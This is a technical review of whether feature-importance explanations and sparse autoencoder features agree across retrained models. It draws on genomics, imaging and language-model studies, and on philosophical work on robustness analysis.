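| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.46 | 160 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.43 | 244 | 0.85 |

Gradient SHAP is a gradient-based version of SHAP, and smoothing means SmoothGrad. Without smoothing, plain gradients were the most consistent method and also the most correct, with the highest recall and precision. With smoothing, the other three methods still varied more than plain gradients but recovered slightly more planted variants, 244 compared with 234. Precision follows consistency more closely than recall does. However, the last three methods have nearly identical results, so the table is closer to three independent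 comparisons than eight.

The differences in recall came almost entirely from dominant and recessive variants. Every method found all 100 additive variants, as did a standard genetic analysis that tests each variant separately. Without smoothing, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients found only 39 or 40 of the dominant variants, while plain gradients found 99. Those three methods also found just one recessive variant, as many as a random ranking would find. Smoothing raised their counts to 99 dominant and 24 recessive variants.

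The improvement may have more to do with the choice of reference input than with smoothing out noise, which is Reynolds and Pan's explanation. These three methods compare each genotype with the most common one, so a variant scores zero for everyone who has the most common genotype. Only 10 to 14% of people carried each dominant variant, so at least 86% of its scores were zero. SmoothGrad adds noise to every genotype, which moves it away from the reference. Plain gradients need no reference here, and smoothing hardly changed their recall. If this explanation is right, the three methods missed variants mainly because of how they define importance, not because of differences between training runs.

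The benchmark also can't show whether the variants that several networks' top lists share are the true ones, because the ten networks' data didn't include the planted variants. It compares a method's average consistency with its correctness on a different network. Researchers could test this more directly by planting the 400 variants in all ten networks' data and checking whether variants on all ten top lists were more often planted or real than variants on only one.

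The consistency measure is also only loosely related to top-K overlap. It is a median over all variants, 99% of which are outside the top 1%. A variant with no effect can have a fairly stable score, because averaging the magnitudes of its scores over thousands of people always gives a positive number.

Reynolds and Pan conclude that stability depends more on the explanation method than on network depth, but their figures suggest that depth matters about as much. In smaller sets of five networks, the median variation was 0.29 to 0.34 with two hidden layers and 0.36 to 0.44 with four, depending on the method.

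The length of the list affected correctness more than either. The precision of plain gradients fell from 0.92 in the top 1% to 0.36 in the top 20%, so nearly two thirds of the real variants in the longer list were probably no more informative than decoys. At that length, two networks could have a high overlap ratio even if most of the variants they shared were irrelevant.

### Consistency within one network

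*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) measured consistency without training a second network. It studied networks that predict the activity of a DNA sequence. Such networks should respond to motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. If a network has learned a motif, that pattern should receive high scores in many sequences, while high scores caused by noise should fall on different letters in each sequence.

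Their simpler metric takes the highest-scoring 10% of positions in each sequence and counts the six-letter strings found there. It then compares each string's frequency p with its frequency q in the sequences as a whole:

D = Σ p log(p / q).

D is zero if the high-scoring positions contain the same mixture of strings as everywhere else, and it grows as a few strings dominate. A string that makes up 10% of the high-scoring positions but 0.1% of all positions adds 0.10 × ln(100) = 0.46 to D. The second metric averages the scores over windows of three letters and measures how tightly the resulting patterns cluster.

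Neither metric compares two models, so both can give the opposite result from top-K overlap. If one network has learned only motif A and a retrained copy has learned only motif B, both could have a high D even though their top-K lists would share nothing. Two networks that highlight the same random-looking letters would have a high overlap ratio and a low D.

To test the metrics, Majdandzic and colleagues used 20,000 artificial sequences with motifs planted at known positions. They trained 390 networks with various designs and kept the 327 that predicted very well. For each network, they divided the average score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This signal-to-noise ratio was unrelated to how well the networks predicted, but it tended to rise with both consistency metrics.

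The strength of that relationship depends on the kind of network. They report averages for 26 designs, half of which used an exponential function in the first layer and half a simpler function called ReLU. Across all 26 averages, the signal-to-noise ratio correlates at 0.83 with the clustering metric and 0.38 with the string metric. But the exponential designs had higher signal-to-noise ratios (about 2.1 on average, compared with 1.0) and much tighter clusters, which accounts for much of the 0.83. Among the ReLU designs alone, the correlations are about 0.1 for the clustering metric and 0.82 for the string metric. Among the exponential designs, they are 0.64 and 0.24. Consistency was therefore informative about correctness, but the more informative metric depended on the design, and someone with real data would not know in advance which one to trust.

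Majdandzic and colleagues also acknowledge that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many. Choosing networks by consistency could therefore favour explanations that are correct but incomplete.

The researchers then applied the metrics to 26 networks that predict which stretches of human DNA are accessible to proteins. The networks that predicted best were not the most consistent. The more consistent ones seemed to show known motifs more clearly, but the researchers had to judge this by eye because there was no known answer for these sequences.

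### A vote among image classifiers

In *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of the same images from 81 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 85 networks further trained to recognise bird species. For each image, they rescaled every network's importance scores and averaged them into a consensus. A network's consensus score is the similarity between its explanation and that average.

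Networks with higher consensus scores were usually more accurate. With LIME, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.91 on the bird images. With SmoothGrad, it was 0.78 and 0.88. Smaller sets of 20 networks for cars, flowers and food gave correlations between 0.88 and 0.95.

Much of this comes from the difference between weak and strong networks. AlexNet, one of the oldest, classified 57.5% of the ImageNet pictures correctly and had a consensus score of 0.59, far below most of the others. Among the 16 networks of the ResNet family, Li and colleagues found no positive correlation. For example, one large ResNet was right 80.1% of the time and scored 0.79, while a small one was right 71.5% of the time and scored 0.82. A low consensus score may therefore help identify a poor network, but it doesn't help much in choosing between good ones.

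Li and colleagues tested the explanations against outlines that people had drawn of the birds in the photographs. They measured how well the importance scores separated the bird's pixels from the background, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With LIME, the consensus scored 0.70 and the best single network 0.64. With SmoothGrad, they scored 0.82 and 0.80. Networks closer to the consensus also matched the outlines better, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. A committee of about 15 networks worked nearly as well as the full 85.

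This is good evidence that agreement between models helps locate the object in a picture, but weaker evidence about which features identify the species. Suppose one network relies on the beak, another on the wing and a third on the tail. The average of their explanations covers more of the bird than any one of them, so it matches the outline better, even though no network uses the whole bird. If a network correctly identified a species from its beak alone, its explanation would match the outline poorly and be far from the consensus.

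The position of the birds could also explain part of both the agreement and the match with the outlines. If photographers tend to put the bird in the middle, explanations that favour the middle will agree with each other and overlap with the bird. Comparing the consensus with the average of all the outlines would show how much this matters.

### Chest X-rays and the average mask

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight explanation methods on networks that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, using images on which experts had marked the affected area. To measure consistency, they compared the maps from two separately trained networks with the same architecture, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images.

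XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, was the most consistent method and matched the experts' markings best. For pneumonia, its similarity between networks was 0.84 and its match with the markings 0.52, on a scale much like the one for the birds. Yet XRAI failed the test in which researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, because its maps stayed too similar to the originals. Part of both its consistency and its accuracy may therefore come from the structure of the image rather than from what the network learned.

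The average of all the expert markings in the training and validation data scored 0.47 for pneumonia, higher than every method except XRAI. This average mask doesn't depend on the patient's X-ray or the network, so it would pass any consistency test perfectly and still do fairly well on correctness.

How well an explanation matches expert markings can also depend on the seed. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the overlap between the peaks of the explanation maps and the regions marked by experts varied substantially across five chest X-ray training runs that differed only in their starting weights.

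### From planted features to real ones

Planted features are easier to find than most real ones because nothing else in the data can replace them. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, give a formula that shows why. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, the expected prediction error of a fitted linear model is

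noise variance + E[Δwᵀ C Δw],

where Δw is the difference between the true and the fitted weights, and C is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features are independent and have a variance of 1, the second term is simply the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Any mistake about a feature's importance then makes predictions worse, and training tends to correct it.

Correlation between features weakens this link. Suppose a model moves a weight of 1 from the correct feature to one that has correlation ρ with it. Then Δw = (1, −1), and the prediction error rises by 2 − 2ρ. The increase is 2 if the features are independent but only 0.04 if ρ = 0.98, so fitting the data does little to prevent the mistake.

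Reynolds and Pan generated each additive, dominant or recessive variant separately, so none had a close substitute. In real genomes, people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, and Reynolds and Pan note that their simulation may not capture this. Caraker and colleagues found that correlation also makes rankings less stable, so we should expect recall and agreement to be lower for real variants than for planted ones.

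Feature lists can disagree without being wrong, as with the breast cancer gene lists. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* reports a simulation in which ten independent features all had real effects. Repeated LIME explanations of a single random forest became less stable as those effects became closer in size.

Confounders can make models agree on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Chen and colleagues give an example from brain scans, where head movement distorts the measurements. Suppose one measurement equals the trait minus the movement, and another equals the movement alone. Their sum is the trait, so every linear model that predicts the trait perfectly gives both a weight of 1. These weights are consistent and describe the models accurately, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the trait.

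In this example, the mistake disappears if importance is defined as a feature's covariance with the model's prediction, because that covariance is zero for the second measurement. This definition also made importance much more consistent on scans from 5,260 children. For one kind of model predicting cognitive scores, the reliability between two halves of the sample was 0.75, compared with 0.16 for the raw weights. But if children with lower scores also moved more, movement would correlate with the trait, and the second measurement would look important in both halves of the sample.

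The decoys in the height study have the same limitation. Shuffling a variant between people removes every link with height, including links that come from ancestry or region. A variant linked to height only through ancestry or region could therefore score higher than its decoy, appear in all ten networks' top lists, and count as correct in the estimated precision. Reynolds and Pan reduced this risk by including only participants who identified as white British and excluding close relatives, but they did not adjust for differences in ancestry within that group.

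## Sparse autoencoders: features that must be matched before they can be counted

A gene has the same name in every model, so comparing two lists of genes only requires checking which names appear in both. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features during training, so the features from two runs have no shared names. Researchers must first match the features, and the overlap they report depends on how they match them.

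### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

For every token it processes, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called an activation. An SAE rewrites this activation, x, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f_d a_d.

Each direction a is a feature, which researchers hope stands for something people can recognise, such as jazz or comments in code. An encoder computes the coefficients f from x, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by those coefficients. Training adjusts both to make the sum as close to x as possible while keeping most coefficients at zero. Standard SAEs penalise the size of the coefficients, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. Here k is the number of features active for one token, for example 16 out of 32,768. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary.

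The numbering of the features is arbitrary. Swapping features 17 and 4,002, along with their encoder weights, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. If two runs start from different random weights, nothing in training makes feature 17 in one correspond to feature 17 in the other.

### Matching the features of two runs

Matching starts from the cosine similarity between every direction in one run and every direction in the other. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose run A and run B have three features each, with these similarities:

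| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

B2 is the closest feature to both A1 and A2, but a one-to-one matching can use it only once. Of the six possible matchings, the one that pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 has the highest total, 0.95 + 0.65 + 0.40 = 2.00. For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying them all.

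The last step is to choose a threshold, keep the pairs that reach it, and divide the number kept by the number of features in a run. Some researchers skip the one-to-one matching and count every feature whose nearest neighbour in the other run reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Shared fraction, one-to-one | Shared fraction, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
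| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The same two runs can therefore be counted as sharing all of their features or a third of them. At a threshold of 0.7, the result also depends on whether B2 can be matched to both A1 and A2.

Chance matches are rarely a concern at these thresholds. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.018, so a cosine of 0.7 would almost never occur by chance.

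### 30% shared features and an average similarity of 0.80

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. The training runs differed only in the seed for the starting weights, but the SAEs shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. They conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

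Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They propose a measure without a threshold, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient. For two dictionaries A and A′ with d features each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/d) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the d pairs of a one-to-one matching and the maximum is over all such matchings. The absolute value lets a direction match its exact opposite. In the example above, PW-MCC is 2.00/3 = 0.67.

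TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of about 0.80 in Song and colleagues' main experiment. These SAEs had 16,384 features and were trained on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 500 million tokens of text. Random dictionaries of this size would score at most about 0.15. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so settings chosen by another criterion would probably give a lower score.

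A PW-MCC of 0.80 could come from 80% perfect matches and 20% unrelated pairs, or from a similarity of 0.80 for every pair, so it isn't the percentage of features shared. In Song and colleagues' counts for two of the runs, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58. Their SAEs therefore seem to agree much more than Paulo and Belrose's, even allowing for the different measures. Song and colleagues' SAEs were also an eighth of the size, came from a much smaller language model and had settings chosen for consistency.

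The two studies differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than standard ones, even with the same number of active features, while Song and colleagues found TopK among the most stable of seven kinds. Applying both measures to both sets of SAEs would show whether the difference comes from the measures or from how the SAEs were trained.

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. They generated a description of each feature automatically and had a language model rate how alike the matched descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58. This supports setting the threshold well above 0.5, although each average covers only 20 pairs. The top group is also too broad to show whether pairs at 0.6 match in meaning as well as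 pairs at 0.9.

They argue that researchers should routinely report consistency along with reconstruction error and sparsity. Reconstruction always improves as a TopK SAE keeps more features active, so it can't identify the best number, whereas PW-MCC falls when the number is too high or too low. Researchers also share SAEs and reuse the descriptions of their features, which is risky if another run would produce different features. In their experience, two or three runs were enough for a stable estimate. They accept that researchers doing a one-off study may have better uses for their computing budget, but say the missing check should then be listed as a limitation.

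### Consistency when the true features are known

To test PW-MCC, Song and colleagues generated data from known features and used the same matching to compare each learned dictionary with the true one. With 16 true features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, TopK SAEs with 16 features reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true features. Standard SAEs peaked at 0.72 and ended at 0.63. In both cases, PW-MCC ended close to this similarity, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that PW-MCC is a good substitute for it when the true features are unknown.

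The result for standard SAEs is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions in only 8 dimensions are often fairly close to each other, so two random sets of 16 would score roughly 0.6 under this matching. The standard SAEs may therefore have recovered very little.

PW-MCC was a less accurate guide when the dictionary had the wrong size:

| Features in the SAE | True features | Similarity to the truth | PW-MCC |
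|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When a sparse autoencoder has 160 features but there are only 80 true ones, two runs can both recover the true features closely and still disagree with each other. Part of the gap between similarity to the truth and PW-MCC arises because the first is averaged over only the 80 best-matched features, while PW-MCC also includes the 80 spare ones. With too few features, the runs matched both the truth and each other less closely.

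Song and colleagues also use a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most k directions, that no two different sets of k coefficients produce the same activation, and that the data cover enough combinations. Then any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly are identical, apart from the order and scale of their features. The theorem uses k × C(d, k)² combinations, which is 940,800 for d = 16 and k = 3. The TopK SAEs did well with 50,000 examples, so agreement doesn't require this many. But no dataset could cover the combinations for 16,384 features, and Song and colleagues don't treat the theorem as a guarantee for real language models.

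### Dictionary size, training length and the threshold

Studies from late 2026 show how much an overlap figure depends on the set-up. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a Google model's text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole passages. They matched features one-to-one to maximise the number of pairs above 0.7, the same threshold Paulo and Belrose used.

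| Features per SAE | Matched across seeds | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% |

The shared fraction fell as the dictionaries grew, but the number of shared features rose from 470 to 17,856. Dictionary size may not be the only cause of the drop, because the largest SAEs also had 64 active features instead of 32.

Overlap also depends on training length. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a small language model and measured overlap by counting nearest neighbours with a cosine above 0.9. Between runs with different starting weights, overlap rose during training to 0.198 after 200 million activations. Between two runs that shared their starting weights but saw the data in different orders, it fell to 0.300. The starting weights therefore still affected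 overlap at the end of training, and both figures might change with longer training. When Li trained SAEs of the same size repeatedly on only 12,288 different activations, overlap was below 0.0001, so a low figure can also come from too little data.

However, longer training can reduce the share of true features that SAEs recover. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on artificial data with 384 known features. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some direction in the dictionary was at least 0.927. The share of recovered features fell from about two thirds at 5,000 training steps to 22–33% at 10,000.

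At the end of training, 55% of the features counted as recovered under at least one seed but not all three. Yet the average similarity between a true feature and its best match ranged only from 0.901 to 0.907 across seeds. Many features had similarities close to 0.927, so small differences between runs moved them across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, each run recovered at least 97% of the features. This is an extreme case of the near-ties that change top-K lists, and a good reason to report the shared fraction at several thresholds. Tajfar and Tajfar didn't test a language model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in one.

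### What the unmatched features are

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the features that don't match. They could be artefacts of one run, real features that the other run happened to miss, or the same content divided at a different level of detail.

An earlier version of *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that a feature found in several runs is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. That is reasonable, although features can also recur because the runs share an error. A feature found in only one run isn't necessarily an artefact.

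In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the language model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. This fits the view that unstable features are artefacts, but a real feature that is rarely active would also have little effect on average.

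Peng and colleagues' counts rule out the idea that each run samples evenly from a larger, fixed-size pool of real features. If two runs each drew d features at random from a pool of N, they would share a fraction d/N, so larger dictionaries would overlap more. In the experiment, they overlapped less. The implied pool size, d divided by the shared fraction, also grew with the dictionary, from about 560 features to 4,700 and then 60,000.

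Peng and colleagues propose a pool in which some features are much more common than others. They assume that activations are sums of a few "atomic" features, and predict that SAEs recover the most common ones first. Every run would then learn the common features, and runs would differ mainly in the rare ones. In support of this, 73% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072.

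This supports the theory's account of the shared features more than it shows that the unmatched ones are real. If the unmatched features were real and one run happened to include them, we would expect larger SAEs to contain many of them. But only 48% of the features in an SAE with 32,768 features had a match in both of the larger SAEs, compared with 54% that had a match in a second run of the same size. The 48% is somewhat lower because it requires a match in both. A more direct test would search the largest SAE for only the features that differ between two seeds.

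Differences in the level of detail can also prevent matches. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, an SAE with 512 features had a single feature for words beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, many of those words activated separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. The largest SAE had both the general feature and the narrower ones. Two runs of the same size might divide such a group of words among features differently, and a one-to-one matching would then miss much of what the runs have in common.

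Li tested this by trying to rebuild each direction from one run as a positively weighted sum of directions from another. A single direction was enough to reach a cosine of 0.9 for 20% of them, and combinations of several reached it for a further 51%. When Li randomly rotated the second dictionary as a control, almost none could be rebuilt. This is good evidence that the runs have more in common than one-to-one matching suggests. However, the rotation also moves the directions away from the part of the space where the activations lie, so the control doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from both dictionaries covering the same region.

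Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features did not reappear individually but together occupied reproducible subspaces, which are lower-dimensional parts of the activation space. For example, two perpendicular directions define a plane, and turning both by 45 degrees within that plane gives a new pair that defines the same plane. The cosine between an original direction and a turned one is at most 0.71, so none would match at a threshold of 0.9.

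Together, these results suggest that many unmatched features are different descriptions of shared content, not pure noise. They don't show that the language model uses either description. The 29% of directions that Li couldn't rebuild are more likely to be artefacts, but some could be real features that the other run lacks.

### Whether the most active features agree more

Restricting the comparison to the most active features does raise agreement. Song and colleagues grouped the matched features of two TopK SAEs by how often they were active:

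| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Keeping only the last two groups, about a fifth of the features, raises the average from 0.83 to 0.89. The gain is modest because very rare features are a small part of this dictionary. Common features were also more likely to persist in Peng and colleagues' larger SAEs. When they compared a feature with matches in all the larger SAEs to one without, the persistent feature was the more common one in 80 to 92% of cases. The relationship between frequency and persistence was weaker in their smallest SAEs.

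Matched features also tend to be active on the same tokens. When an active feature had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the partner was active on the same token 84% of the time, compared with 8% when Li shuffled the tokens.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the strict cutoff in TopK SAEs. Li compared attribution graphs, which record how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. A graph rebuilt from another run's features reproduced 85% of the original when Li kept all of those features, but only 47% with just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. So two runs can list different active features for a token even when the features missing from one list were nearly active in that run.

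A top-K comparison of SAE features should select the K most active features in one run and search the other run's entire dictionary for their matches. If it selected the top K in both runs first, it would count a feature as missing when its match ranked just below the cutoff. Even with a full search, high agreement among common features is weak evidence that rare ones agree. Song and colleagues warn that relying on consistency could lead researchers to overlook rare but important features, such as those for minority groups or languages with little training text.

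## When agreement between models is evidence about the world

A feature can appear in every top-K list because it matters in the world, or because all the models share something that puts it there. Biologists faced a similar problem with models they wrote by hand. Every model of an ecosystem simplifies, so a result might come from the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models still lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

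One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Three models support it. The first has two possible environments, the second has a continuous range of them, and the third adds the rules of inheritance.

Levins also describes a case where agreement was misleading. Two quite different models implied that species with a higher growth rate g have smaller average populations. In both models, a high g speeds up population crashes as well as recoveries, which nobody had intended g to mean. Adding outside predation to the simpler model can reverse the result. With population x, environmental capacity N and predation rate p, that model becomes

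dx/dt = g x (N − x)/N − p x.

The population settles at N(1 − p/g), which rises with g. If N = 1,000 and p = 0.1, raising g from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

### The objection and the replies

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that agreement guarantees a true conclusion only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the shared conclusion may be false. They also argued that Levins's models can't be independent, because he requires them to share an assumption. If that assumption is wrong, all the models can be wrong in the same way.

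In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) separated the models' common core, C, from the parts that vary, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result R when combined with V₁, with V₂, and with every other reasonable alternative, then R follows from C alone. Observation is still needed to establish whether C is true.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, therefore states such results as conditionals. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is gb/m, where g is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is how efficiently predators turn food into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers g and raises m, so the prey increase relative to the predators. This still happens if the model also limits the number of prey, although that limit removes the simplest model's endless population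 cycles. Weisberg concludes that if predators and prey limit each other in this way, and nothing else interferes, the pesticide will favour the prey.

Models retrained on the same data also share an architecture and an explanation method, and differ only in the seed. Researchers can try as many seeds as they like, so agreement can be strong evidence that this procedure, applied to these data, favours these features. But changing the seed doesn't test whether the data represent patients elsewhere, because every model is trained on the same data.

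McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that whether a set of equations implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from seeing the derivation. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers don't know in advance which assumptions a result needs. Deriving the result without one of them can therefore reasonably increase their confidence that it depends on the core. This reply also applies to training, since nobody can work out a network's top features without running the code. However, Lehtinen accepts that agreement between theoretical models is not in itself empirical evidence.

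Trained models are more closely connected to the world than theoretical models are, because their data come from it. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, shows why this matters with an example of bathroom scales. If scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because weight causes the readings and the scales are unlikely to share a fault. A theoretical model's conclusion has no such causal connection to the world. A trained model is more like a scale, but retraining on the same data is like asking ten people to read one scale, where agreement makes a misreading unlikely but the scale could still be wrong.

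### How much a second model adds

Suppose a feature has a 0.3 probability of mattering before anyone trains a model. A model lists it with probability 0.8 if it matters and 0.1 if it doesn't. If one model lists it, the probability that it matters becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77.

If a second, independent model also lists it, the probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.8²) / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1²) = 0.192 / 0.199 = 0.96.

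Probabilities can be multiplied like this only if the two listings are independent both when the feature matters and when it doesn't (Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*). If the second model always lists the same features as the first, errors included, its list adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.77.

In an intermediate case, which is probably more realistic, half of the 0.1 comes from a flaw in the data that makes every model list the feature, and the other half comes from the seed. The models also either all list a real feature or all miss it. The table compares the three cases. The overlap ratio is the share of one model's listed features that the other also lists.

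| Errors | Expected overlap | Probability after two models list the feature | After very many do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.96 | Nearly 1 |
| Half shared | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fully shared | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The overlap between two models' top-K features is highest where the second model adds the least evidence. High overlap isn't a bad sign in itself, because very accurate independent models would also agree often. But the overlap ratio can't distinguish such models from ones that share their errors.

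Stegenga and Menon give two historical examples of evidence with a shared weak point. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure in bacteria, the mesosome, using several techniques and both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, and the evidence for it had relied on a shared way of preparing the samples. In 1944, six kinds of test indicated that DNA was the substance that transformed one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six used the same purified material, which might have contained some protein. They were right about this weakness, but the conclusion was correct. Retrained models have a similar weak point when they share training data. Each extra model then adds less evidence, but the shared data doesn't make the common features wrong.

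The starting probability also matters. If only 1% of genes are relevant, a gene that two independent models both list has just a 0.39 probability of being relevant. Agreement can increase confidence in a result without making it high, a distinction that *Derivational Robustness and Independence* draws in reply to Harris. High confidence requires much more independence.

Agreement can even count against a feature. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which blond hair and type A blood are each evidence for a suspect from one town, but the combination is rarer in that town than elsewhere. Something similar can happen when a relevant feature has a close substitute. Suppose that each model independently lists such a feature with probability 0.5. Suppose also that every model lists 30% of irrelevant features, which are artefacts, and no model lists the rest. With the same starting probability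 of 0.3, one listing raises the probability that the feature is relevant to 0.42. A second lowers it to 0.26, because two models both list a relevant feature with probability 0.25 and an irrelevant one with probability 0.3.

### What each new run can rule out

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new test is useful if it could rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests left open. He argues that full independence is rare in science and is the wrong requirement. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant moving in water. Pollen from other plants moved too, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause. Powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out a life force. The experiments were otherwise very similar.

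By this standard, what changes between runs is more important than the number of runs:

| Change | Rival explanation it can help rule out |
|---|---|
| New seed | The random choices in one training run |
| New patients from the same hospitals | Chance patterns in one sample |
| Different kind of model | A preference built into one architecture |
| New hospitals | Cues specific to the original hospitals |
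| Changing the feature in an experiment | A correlation with no causal effect behind it |

After enough seeds, additional seeds rule out almost nothing new. Controls can also rule out rival explanations. The P-NET study shuffled labels to test whether the network's wiring could explain its rankings, and planted features test whether an explanation method can find a known answer.

### A misleading list with perfect overlap

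*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) gives an example that retraining can't resolve, with the same structure as the earlier head-movement example. The target is a brain signal, s. One sensor records the signal plus independent noise, s + n, and another records only the noise, n.

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts w₁(s + n) + w₂n. If s and n each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its average squared error is

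(1 − w₁)² + (w₁ + w₂)².

This is zero only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so every model that predicts perfectly subtracts the second sensor from the first. The best model without the second sensor has an error of 0.5, so training strongly favours using both.

If 18 irrelevant sensors are added, every well-trained model still has the same top-2 set, so the overlap ratio is 1, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. The list is faithful, because shuffling the second sensor's values would raise the error from 0 to 2. But a researcher who concluded that the second sensor records brain activity would be wrong, since n alone provides no information about s.

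The list would be correct if the question were which features help to predict s when used together. Once the first sensor's reading is known, the second sensor's reading helps to predict s because it shows how much of the first is noise. The mistake is to assume that a feature that is useful in combination with another is also related to the target on its own.

Testing on new patients or hospitals wouldn't expose this mistake if their sensors picked up the same kind of noise. Haufe and colleagues' remedy is again to score each sensor by how it varies with the model's output, which gives 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second.

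### Cues that every retrained model can learn

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) documented a case where the data were misleading. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis. Networks trained on such data did well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Explanations of their predictions often highlighted text markers near the edge of the image as well as the lungs.

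Training with new seeds doesn't solve this problem. Suppose hospital A supplies 90% of the positive images and 10% of the negative ones, hospital B supplies the rest, and each hospital prints its own marker on its images. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, the marker alone classifies 90% correctly. If signs in the lungs classify only 80% correctly, training favours the marker under every seed. Resampling the same images doesn't help either, because the marker still classifies about 90% of them correctly.

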